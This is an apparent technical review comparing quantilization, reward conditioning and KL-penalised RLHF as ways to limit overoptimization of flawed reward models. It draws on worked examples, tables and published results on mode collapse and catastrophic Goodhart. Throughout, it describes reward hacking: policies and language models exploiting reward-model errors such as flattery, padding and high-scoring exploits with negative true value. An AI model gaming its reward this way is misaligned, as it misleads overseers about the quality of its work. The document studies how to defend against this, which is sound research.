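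In the third case, large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of texts by 50 points and underrates another 1% by 50 points, so its average error is zero. A 0.1-quantilizer may keep all of the overrated texts and drop the underrated ones, in which case the reward model overrates the quantilizer's outputs by five points on average. A developer who wants the k/q guarantee must therefore measure overrating without letting underrating offset it.

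In *When to use quantilization*, a forum post from the same year, Carey lists what has to hold for quantilization to be worthwhile:

- Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough for the task.
- The explicit reward or the demonstrations must contain everything important.
- The system must not make rare, enormous benefits any less frequent.
- The explicit reward must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation.

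He thought it was unrealistic to assume any limit on benefits or harms for fully general, autonomous tasks. He left open whether any important tasks meet all four conditions.

Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, when the aim was to reach the goal quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, when the aim was to travel without falling. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, so their training was closer to filtered fine-tuning than to training with labels.

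Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it on true performance each time. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but larger values of q brought no substantial gain over imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though Video Pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Staying close to human behaviour therefore protected performance, but selecting for a high score clearly helped in only one case. The reinforcement learners had no penalty for moving away from the demonstrations, so they are a poor stand-in for RLHF with a KL penalty.

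### Kolb's proposal to quantilize by inference

LessWrong's page on quantilization describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. A contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, told a reader that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Kolb proposed a way to train one for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, where volunteers do research in small teams. The plan was to test it on simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, and perhaps on small language models with a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. Kolb does not appear to have published any results.

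The proposal starts from the same equivalence as threshold conditioning, with p(trajectory | return ≥ β) as the target. A trajectory is a whole sequence of actions and events, and its return is its total reward. A hard threshold causes problems for some existing algorithms that treat reinforcement learning as this kind of inference, because it gives every trajectory below β a weight of zero. Kolb replaces it with a smooth weight, σ((return − β)/α), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to one and α sets how gradual the rise is. As α shrinks to zero, the weight approaches the hard threshold. Because the smooth weight never exceeds one, its density ratio is still capped at one divided by the average weight under the base distribution.

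In soft Q-learning, the change means replacing the return with log σ(return − β), taking α as one. A return three points below β becomes −3.05, a return equal to β becomes −0.69, and a return three points above β becomes −0.05. The agent therefore gains a lot by reaching the threshold β but little by going beyond it. If β is far above any return the agent can reach, σ is approximately exponential, and the algorithm's target becomes the exponential tilt, which is the optimum of KL-penalised RLHF.

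## The view that RLHF with a KL penalty is also conditioning

RLHF with a KL penalty may share any safety advantage that reward conditioning gets from sampling from a reweighted copy of the base distribution. Its optimum, the exponential tilt, is also such a copy, and Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that it is the result of a Bayesian update. Their mathematics is correct, but the two methods can still give very different weight to the highest-scoring outputs, where a reward model's worst errors may be.

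### The best model under a KL penalty

KL-penalised RLHF looks for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β·E_π[log(π(x)/π₀(x))].

To find it, multiply each output's base probability by exp(r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(x) in the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

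J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it also underlies variational inference, a standard way to approximate a Bayesian update.

Z cancels when we compare two outputs, so each extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by exp(1/β). In the earlier example, where "seven" scores a hundredth of a point above the other nine numbers, a penalty of β = 0.1 leaves all ten almost equally likely. At β = 0.001, "seven" is about 22,000 times as likely as each of the others and has 99.96% of the probability. As β shrinks to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the optimum without a penalty, which produces only the highest-scoring output, or outputs if several tie.

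### Reading the reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. The tilt has the same form, with the base distribution as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues give a case in which the tilt is exactly a Bayesian update. There, r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, so exp(r/β) is that probability and the tilt is the base distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A perfect reward-conditioned model learns the same distribution if labellers mark each text "good" with that probability.

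A smaller β corresponds to stronger evidence. Suppose r is the logarithm of the probability that a reader approves of a text. At β = 0.1, dividing r by β raises this probability to the tenth power, which is the probability that ten independent readers all approve. Suppose also that the base model assigns equal probability to two texts, one approved by 90% of readers and the other by 80%. The tilt makes the first 1.1 times as likely as the second at β = 1, 3.2 times at β = 0.1 and about 10⁵¹ times at β = 0.001. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes the update as modest under a strong penalty and as equivalent to taking the observation as absolute truth under a weak one.

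Reading the tilt literally as conditioning requires rewards with an upper limit, because a probability cannot exceed one. If the rewards have a limit, a developer can subtract it from every score without changing the tilt. Even then, a reward model trained on comparisons estimates only which of two responses a person would prefer, not the probability of a particular event. It is therefore hard to say what the tilted model is conditioned on, whereas a "good" token has a definite meaning.

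Readers of Korbak's forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, disagreed about whether it is good for a model to be a conditional distribution. One commenter thought a model should often converge to zero entropy, because the best action is not random, and that developers who want variety should put it in the reward. He considered staying close to web text a hack, though a useful one for keeping the model from changing too fast for the reward model to stay accurate. Another replied that people may never be able to give good feedback on qualities such as truthfulness, in which case staying close to existing text is an important defence against optimising for bad feedback. Korbak thought the answer depended on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of text.

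### Sampling the tilt from a reward-conditioned model

A reward-conditioned model can also reproduce the optimum of KL-penalised RLHF. In the appendix to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks gives a recipe for β = 1, which extends to other values. Let p(R) be the share of base outputs with reward R. First draw a reward R with probability proportional to p(R)·exp(R/β), then ask the model for an output with that exact reward. The probability of getting an output x with reward R is

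[p(R)·exp(R/β)/Z] × [π₀(x)/p(R)] = π₀(x)·exp(R/β)/Z,

which is the tilt. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) uses a similar procedure for agents that play video games. The agent repeatedly samples a "high-but-plausible" target return and then an action that fits it. This changes only how the agent acts, so its training remains ordinary next-token prediction.

The choice of β matters a lot in the earlier example of 1,000 graded replies, which included fifty nines and a single flattering ten. Under Marks's recipe with β = 1, we would request a nine 18 times as often as a ten. With β = 0.2, we would request a ten three times as often as a nine.

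Marks called this version "much more aggressive" than conditioning on a fixed reward or a percentile, and was more nervous about its safety. He expected it to overfit a frozen reward model about as much as KL-regularised reinforcement learning does. A model trained only to predict can therefore exploit a reward model as much as optimal RLHF does. Any protection against this comes from requesting a reward that ordinary outputs often reach.

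The recipe requires the model to estimate how common each reward is, and Marks was unsure how to arrange this for generative models that do not predict rewards explicitly. A commenter added that in tasks involving chance, the exponential weighting makes an agent act as though it will always be lucky.

### A threshold and a tilt on the same scores

Suppose the base model's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Conditioning on the top tenth removes scores below 1.28. Tilting moves the whole curve up by 1/β without changing its shape, and its KL divergence from the base model is 1/(2β²). The table compares conditioning with two tilts, one with the same mean and one with the same KL.

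| Distribution | Mean score | KL (nats) | Outputs scoring above 4 | Density ratio at a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0.003% | 1 |
| Top tenth | 1.755 | 2.30 | 0.03% | 10 |
| Tilt, same mean (β = 0.57) | 1.755 | 1.54 | 1.2% | 240 |
| Tilt, same KL (β = 0.47) | 2.15 | 2.30 | 3.2% | 530 |

The tilt reaches the same mean as conditioning with two-thirds of the KL, the lowest possible for that mean. But it produces outputs that score above 4 about forty times as often. Its density ratio is 7 at a score of 2, 41 at 3 and about 1,400 at 5, while the conditioned model's stays at 10. Outputs above 4 still contribute less than a tenth of a nat to the tilt's KL, because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio.

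The two methods therefore differ in the cap on the density ratio rather than in the KL. The cap helps if the reward model's worst errors have extreme scores, as they may when errors are heavy-tailed. It does not help with errors that score only moderately well. About 86% of the conditioned model's outputs score between 1.28 and 2.19, compared with 35% for the equal-mean tilt. If the reward model's mistakes are concentrated in that range, conditioning makes them more common than the tilt does.

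RLHF can have the same cap if the developer changes the reward. Suppose every text in the top tenth earns one point and every other text earns nothing. At β = 0.2, the optimum makes each text in the top tenth 9.4 times as likely as before, and no smaller β can raise this above 10. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the conditioned distribution. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar target for a dialogue system that must never curse, in which texts with curses get zero probability and all others keep their relative probabilities.

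Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that expected reward during RLHF training is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues say the Bayesian account does not yet explain this pattern, but the bell-curve example may. Tilts of a bell curve follow the pattern exactly, since their mean is √(2·KL). However, a model partway through training may not be a tilt.

### Why RLHF outputs collapse anyway

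Nothing collapses in this example. The tilted scores have the same spread as the base scores, and the tilt keeps more variety among the texts than conditioning does. Suppose the base model spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 replies, so that each nat of KL removes one nat of entropy. Conditioning on the top tenth leaves 1,000 equally likely replies. The tilt with the same mean score has as much entropy as about 2,100 equally likely replies. At equal proxy reward, perfectly optimised RLHF keeps more variety than perfect conditioning, so mode collapse must have another cause.

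One possible cause of mode collapse is a small β combined with a small number of top answers. Among 10,000 replies with normally distributed scores, the best typically beats the second best by about a quarter of a standard deviation. At β = 0.1, that gap makes the best reply about 12 times as likely as the second best.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make the optimum itself narrow, so even perfect training would lose variety. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started out equally likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every output keeps a nonzero probability. That is true of the optimum, but an answer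 with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues also consider equal rewards, as in mathematics, where every correct answer earns one point. The optimal policy then keeps correct answers in the base model's proportions, whatever the value of β. If the base model gives one correct solution 99 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Conditioning on "correct" also preserves these proportions, so reward conditioning has no advantage in this case.

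When answers differ in both reward and base probability, β determines which is more likely under the optimal policy. In one of their examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and an answer about seven times rarer has a reward of 1.0. The common answer is more likely when β is above 0.13, and the rarer one is more likely when β is below it. Both remain likely only when β is near that value.

The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more cautious than the title. It says that common settings "tend to" specify targets concentrated on a single high-reward region.

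One experiment suggests that the training process also causes collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary KL-penalised training, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one run. Most of these runs settled on "1", which the base model already preferred. Because the rewards were equal, the optimum would have kept the two answers in their original ratio, so it cannot explain why one answer disappeared completely, especially in the runs that settled on "2".

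Korbak describes a similar, earlier case in *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. Researchers trained a model without a KL penalty, rewarding any text that contained the word "Paris". Many different sentences would have earned full reward, and repeating the word earned nothing extra, but the model learned to mention Paris as often as possible.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing expected reward itself. On this account, a KL penalty only counteracts the pressure to collapse, and it needs careful tuning to do so. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of that outcome, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

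Many RLHF runs may stop well before the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. A commenter on Korbak's post similarly noted that a well-tuned PPO can do without the penalty because it already limits how fast the model changes. If so, the formula for the optimum is only a rough guide to what developers get.

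### The two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction affects what happens when training falls short of the target. Maximising J minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), which averages over the model's own outputs. Training a model to predict samples from the target minimises the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), which averages over the target's outputs. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* traces the difference to where the samples come from, which is data in supervised training and the model itself in reinforcement learning.

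Suppose the target divides its probability equally between two groups of good answers, and a model reproduces one group perfectly but never gives an answer from the other. The forward KL is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to answers that make up half the target. The reverse KL is only 0.69 nats. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that when a target is made of separate groups, a model that keeps only a group with weight w has a reverse KL of −log w. Among models that keep a single group, the one that keeps the largest therefore has the lowest reverse KL.

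In RLHF, this KL divergence is multiplied by β and subtracted from the objective. At β = 0.1, dropping half the target lowers the objective by 0.07 points, and dropping a tenth lowers it by 0.01. Small differences in reward, or chance in sampling, could easily outweigh such a reduction. Once the model stops producing a group of answers, a policy gradient also has no samples from that group to bring it back. Likelihood training keeps presenting the missing answers, and the loss is large each time.

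This account is popular, but GX-Chen and colleagues argue that it transfers poorly to language models. The textbook illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A model flexible enough to match the target can bring either divergence to zero, and in GX-Chen and colleagues' demonstration, minimising either one recovered a target with several peaks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) nevertheless attributes collapse in reasoning models to reverse KL. Both views can be partly right. The direction doesn't matter for a flexible model that reaches the optimum, but when training falls short, it strongly affects how much the model is penalised for dropping good answers.

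Forward KL is hard to use in RLHF because it requires samples from the tilted distribution, which aren't available before training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* works around this by approximating the target within each group of answers that the model samples. Texts labelled "good" are already samples from the distribution that the "good" token should produce, so reward conditioning avoids this problem and has an advantage in preserving variety.

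The advantage is limited to the kinds of text the data covers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a simple model with several modes, that forward-KL training on data from only some of the modes removes the others entirely. Conditional pretraining on a broad sample of the web should cover a wide range of good text, but fine-tuning on a few thousand highly rated answers may not, with or without labels.

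### Other penalties

A KL penalty can be a weak defence even when it works as designed. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that a good predictive model tends not to rule out simple behaviours, even ones that the people it imitates would never choose, so an agent can adopt them with only a modest KL penalty. For example, suppose the base model gives a behaviour a probability of one in a million. Doing it every time adds 13.8 nats of KL, which is a penalty of 1.4 points of reward at β = 0.1, and the agent will do so if the behaviour raises the reward by more than that. A density-ratio cap of 10 would limit its probability to one in 100,000. In the paper's experiment, an agent regularised to the language model Mixtral 8x7B did exploit this weakness, with bad but not catastrophic results.

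Reversing the direction of the penalty does not solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the penalty KL(π₀‖π) gives RLHF a different optimum, β·π₀(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward. This optimum can also be narrow, and training towards it differs from forward-KL training on samples from a target. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two penalties on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The usual reverse penalty worked better, probably because the forward penalty kept entropy too high.

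GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a good answer z that has high probability under the base model. Any answer y that scores above a threshold then receives the reward r(z) + β(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)), which makes all such answers equally likely at the optimum. On creative questions, the best version of MARA gave an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard algorithms, although a measure of diversity based on meaning showed no gain. It also scored higher on a reward model not used in training, at 1.60 compared with about 1.3.

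MARA boosts a high-scoring answer more the rarer it is under the base model, which is the opposite of the effect of a quantilizer's cap. If a bizarre text fools the reward model, MARA's optimal policy makes it as likely as the most ordinary good answer. Scores from the second reward model show no sign of this on creative questions, but two reward models can share the same errors.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a penalty that comes closer to a cap. It replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the density ratio averaged over the new model's outputs, minus one. Because χ² doesn't take the logarithm of the ratio, as KL does, it penalizes extreme ratios far more heavily. The earlier model that gave 10% of its probability to a one-in-a-billion text has a KL of only 1.7 nats but a χ² of about ten million.

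Their guarantee depends on the correlation ρ between the proxy and gold rewards on the base model's outputs. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

gold gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))/ρ.

The square root limits how much of the proxy gain can come from the part of the proxy that is unrelated to gold reward. The penalty can be weaker when the proxy correlates better with gold reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the proxy, where ρ is that correlation.

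For a given mean score, the distribution with the lowest χ² has a density ratio that is zero up to some score and then rises linearly. The next table uses the bell curve again, with a mean of 1.755 for all three methods and an assumed correlation of 0.9.

| Method | χ² | Density ratio at a score of 4 | Outputs scoring above 4 | Guaranteed gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 9.0 | 10 | 0.03% | 0.50 |
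| KL tilt | 20.8 | 240 | 1.2% | −0.26 |
| Lowest χ² | 6.9 | 26 | 0.09% | 0.68 |

The chi-squared penalty therefore closes most of the gap in extreme outputs, and by this guarantee it does better than conditioning. Conditioning also does fairly well, because capping the density ratio at 1/q keeps χ² at or below 1/q − 1. However, under the chi-squared penalty the density ratio rises linearly with the score and has no upper limit, so an error with an extreme enough score can still become far more common than a cap would allow.

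Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and RLHF. It was generally less sensitive than a KL penalty to the chosen penalty strength, and policies trained with it often reached a higher true reward. For tasks with many steps, they recommend measuring divergence over the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes. In some environments, it was hard to tune a penalty on actions alone to prevent reward hacking while still allowing meaningful improvement.

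## The sceptical case: high scores select reward-model errors

The arguments for reward conditioning hold that imitation is a safer way to produce outputs than search. Sceptics think the problem is the high-scoring outputs themselves. If a text scores well because the reward model is wrong about it, any method that favours high scores will favour that text. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* expresses this idea in its title, and its story is about a system that only predicts text.

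A label based on a reward model's score keeps any error in that score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a reward model reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and therefore the same label. Raising the threshold may not help, because texts with extreme scores are often unusual, and Wang and colleagues expect a reward model to be least reliable on unusual outputs, since its training data contained few of them.

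### Overoptimization without reinforcement learning

A few bad outputs with high scores are enough to make reward conditioning overoptimize. Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of a base model's outputs correctly, and those scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 0.1% are exploits, which score 6 but have a true value of −5. The table shows what a perfect learner produces when conditioned on the top fraction of scores.

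| Share of outputs kept | Exploits among them | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.80 | 1.69 |
| 2% | 5% | 2.62 | 2.07 |
| 1% | 10% | 3.03 | 1.93 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 4.68 | −0.82 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, but true value peaks at about the top 2%. At the top 0.2%, the average output is worse than a random draw from the base model. Every exploit scores 6, so a stricter threshold discards only outputs that aren't exploits. The 1/q bound holds throughout, but it permits large errors at strict thresholds. The proxy reward exceeds true value by 0.11 points at the top 10% and by 5.5 points at the top 0.2%, in each case exactly the most that the bound allows.

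RLHF does much worse in this example. The exponential tilt with the same mean proxy reward as the top 10% assigns exploits 17% probability, and its mean true value is slightly below zero. Even with the best β, the tilt reaches a true value of only 0.43, compared with 2.07 for conditioning. The difference comes from the exploits' extreme score. If they scored 2 instead of 6, they would make up 1% of outputs under conditioning on the top 10%, and 0.7% under a tilt with the same mean proxy reward. The example therefore shows that conditioning can overoptimize, but not that it does so as badly as RLHF.

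### Independent errors and heavy tails

Every exploit in the example is harmful by construction. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, instead consider a reward model whose errors are independent of an output's true value. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and ask how the average V among outputs with U ≥ t changes as the threshold t rises.

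Whether true value keeps rising with the score threshold depends on how quickly extreme errors become rarer. If errors follow a bell curve, each further step from the mean reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. A very high score then most likely combines a fairly large error with a fairly high true value, so true value keeps rising with the threshold. If errors are heavy-tailed, extreme values become rarer much more slowly, and a very high score most likely comes from a single huge error. A text with a huge error is on average no better than any other text, so the gain in true value vanishes as the threshold rises. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart. For errors whose probability falls off roughly like exp(−x^c), the boundary between the two cases is at c = 1. Their technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, gives the exact conditions.

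In the next table's example, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the middle column, the error follows the same bell curve. In the last column, it follows Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which looks similar near the centre but produces extreme values far more often.

| Share of outputs kept | Mean true value, bell-curve error | Mean true value, heavy-tailed error |
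|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| 2.1% | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| 0.5% | 2.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.13% | 2.33 | 0.10 |

If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, true reward rises half as much as proxy reward, however strict the threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, true reward is highest when the threshold keeps about 13% of outputs, and stricter thresholds lose most of the gain.

Heavy tails do more damage to RLHF. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy reaches any chosen proxy reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence. With the heavy-tailed error from the table, a model that produces outputs scoring above 1,000 one time in 100, and otherwise copies the base model, gains about 20 points of proxy reward with a KL divergence of 0.09 nats. If it instead produces outputs scoring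 above a million one time in 10,000, it gains about 200 points with only 0.002 nats. True value hardly changes in either case. No KL penalty is strong enough to outweigh the proxy reward that such policies can gain, and the exponential tilt no longer exists because its rescaling constant Z is infinite.

Heavy-tailed error thus hurts conditioning only when the threshold is strict, but in theory it makes a KL penalty fail at every strength. Light-tailed independent error hurts neither method. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case the true value of the RLHF optimum grows without limit as β shrinks, provided true value is unbounded.

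Real RLHF may never find the policies in the heavy-tailed proof. Kwa and colleagues say that the result depends on how training proceeds, and that a reward with an upper limit prevents the problem. A "good" token already imposes such a limit, since every score above the threshold gets the same token. But a limit can also distort the goal. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

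### Are real errors like this?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger reward model's scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with light tails. They then searched for strings with the highest possible scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's text, and the chat model had about a one in 10⁵⁸² chance of writing it.

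In practice, a conditioned model would never produce that string. Conditioning can amplify only errors already present in the base distribution, such as flattery and padding, so the sceptical argument applies only weakly to errors that occur just in gibberish.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, and if those errors were also independent of true value, overoptimization should not occur. But Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors and true value are related, perhaps because the features that a reward model scores too highly also make a text worse. A reviewer of the 2023 post had already called independence implausible. For example, smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with many more lifelike models of people than real ones.

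Errors that are light-tailed and average zero can still cause failure if they depend on true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores every text worth more than 1 or less than −1 correctly. For the mediocre texts in between, it adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2. About one text in a billion is truly worth 6 or more, while about one in 800 is mediocre but scores at least 6 because of the noise. Almost every text that scores above a high threshold is therefore mediocre. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of these high-scoring texts approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the better mediocre texts need a smaller error to pass. In either case, raising the threshold eventually stops helping. If the same noise applied to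 all texts, average true value would keep rising with the threshold.

One commenter objected to the word "catastrophic" because strong selection on independent error only returns true value to its starting point. Thomas and Kwa replied that independence rules out anything worse. But errors that come with harm, like the exploits in the first table, can push true value below that point.

One participant in the discussion assumed by default that reinforcement learning does about as well as conditioning, unless someone deliberately engineers it to favour true value over error. He cited Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which the non-RL method was best-of-n rather than a model trained on labels.

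### Requests beyond the data

When a developer requests a score that no training example reached, the 1/q bound no longer applies and the model has to extrapolate from lower scores.

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, studied ambitious requests in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. In their method, a reward model learns from a small labelled dataset and then labels a much larger one. A diffusion model trains on the larger set and receives a target reward a when it generates. Their theorem limits how far the average true reward can fall short of the target, using three terms:

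- the reward model's error, which matters more as the target moves away from the labelled data;
- the diffusion model's error in imitating the realistic data that would earn the target reward;
- the reward lost when samples stop resembling realistic data at all.

The theorem assumes that realistic data vary in only d independent directions and that reward is linear within them. In the simplest case, the upper limit on the second term grows in proportion to the target a while a is below d, where the data cover the request well. Above d, the limit grows with the square of a, so doubling the target quadruples this part of the possible shortfall. The actual error could be much smaller than this limit.

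Yuan and colleagues also ran a simulation with d = 16. The average reward rose almost in line with the target for modest targets, but fell once the target passed a certain point. This decline was partly built into the setup, because the true reward penalised samples outside the range of realistic data.

A second experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion. The true reward came from an image classifier with a randomly set final layer, which favoured colourful natural scenes. A reward model learned to predict the classifier's scores from small labelled photographs. The experimenters generated 100 images for each combination of five target rewards, from 1 to 16, and five strengths of guidance. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between predicted and true reward. The images also became more vivid and their quality fell.

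This result is weaker evidence about control tokens than it looks. Yuan and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion with the reward model's gradient at each step, so generation directly optimized the reward model's score. A language model conditioned on a "good" token does not use the reward model during generation. The theoretical problem remains even without such steering. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) analyses diffusion models that train directly on reward labels, with no separate reward model, and its performance guarantee still includes a penalty for the distance between the training data and the data needed to match the target.

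### When a high score was luck

Conditioning can fail even if the reward is exactly right, because a good result may have come from chance. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the behaviour of a perfect learner as

π(a|s) = b(a|s) × P(g|s, a)/P(g|s).

Here b(a|s) is the frequency of action a in situation s in the training data, and g is the requested total reward, or return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an equivalent formula. The more often an action preceded the requested return, the more probability it gains, regardless of its average return.

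The agent in the earlier example, which always bets, was asked for an unusually high reward, but Paster and colleagues show that an ordinary request can fail too. In their gambling task, three actions appear equally often in the training data. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. Half of all runs earn exactly 1, and a third of those come from the losing bet. An agent asked for 1 therefore makes that bet a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it is trained on.

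Sometimes no choice of target helps. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, every run gets a reward of either 0 or 1. Suppose a good action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the other 99%. The two actions account for equal numbers of successes, so an agent conditioned on a reward of 1 picks each action half the time. It succeeds in 50% of runs, whereas always taking the good action would succeed in 99%.

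Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a perfect learner falls short of its requested return by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²,

where H is the number of steps, ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently than expected, and α is the share of the data that earned the requested return. Each step earns between 0 and 1, and the agent lowers its request as it collects reward. With ten steps and ε = 0.001, a request that 10% of runs met has a maximum shortfall of 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only 1% of runs met it, the limit is 10.2 points and guarantees nothing.

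Luck plays no part, and ε is zero, when a language model writes a single reply and the scorer always gives the same text the same score. As Kwa and colleagues describe it, the model adds each chosen token to the end of the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Conversations reintroduce chance because the other person's replies vary, and Paster and colleagues name conversation as a task where the method may not work properly. Ratings taken directly from people also reintroduce chance, as an error much like the independent noise that Thomas and Kwa studied.

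Removing luck leaves reward-model errors in place. The guarantee applies to the proxy reward in the label, so a model can fully satisfy it with outputs that exploit the reward model and reliably earn the requested score.

Rare scores are also a problem in tasks without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct such a task with H steps, in which a learner needs around 10^(H/2) training runs before conditioning favours the right first action. For 20 steps, that is ten billion runs. The learner needs runs that went well from beginning to end, because conditioning cannot in general combine good parts of different runs as standard reinforcement learning methods can. Imitating only the best runs, the equivalent of filtered fine-tuning, needs data at a similar rate to conditioning.

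To correct for luck, Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups runs by what the agent did, ignoring how chance events turned out, and labels each run with its group's average return. ESPER raised scores, out of a maximum of 1.0, from 0.80 to 0.99 at the game Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. The nearest equivalent for text would be to label each reply with the average rating from many readers, which costs more than asking one.

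### A moderate target and its cost

Advocates of conditioning can answer most of these objections with their original advice to request a score that is good but common. The model then doesn't need to extrapolate, and requesting a common score limits the damage if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

A moderate target protects against misjudging the reward model. Suppose a developer believes that exploits make up 0.1% of the base outputs, as in the first table, and chooses the best setting for that belief, the top 2%. If exploits actually make up 1%, half of the model's outputs are exploits and their average true value is −1.17. Choosing the top 10% would still give an average of 1.12. If the original belief was right, choosing the top 10% instead of the top 2% lowers the average by 0.38 points.

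A moderate target sacrifices more true value when the reward model is better than the developer feared. With the independent, normally distributed error above, keeping the top 13% instead of the top 0.13% cuts true value by about half, from 2.33 to 1.15. A moderate target also does not protect against luck, as in the gambling task, where half of all runs had already earned the reward that the agent was asked for.

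## What repeated rounds of training do to the bound

A moderate target limits the damage from a flawed reward model only if the developer selects once. Many versions of reward conditioning repeat the selection. The model writes new outputs, the reward model grades them, and the developer retrains the model on the results. Each round selects from the outputs of a model already trained on the previous round's selection, so the caps on the density ratio multiply.

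### Why developers retrain on the model's own outputs

Conditioning and filtered fine-tuning are both limited by their data, which must already contain high-scoring examples. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) calls this requirement "trajectory coverage".

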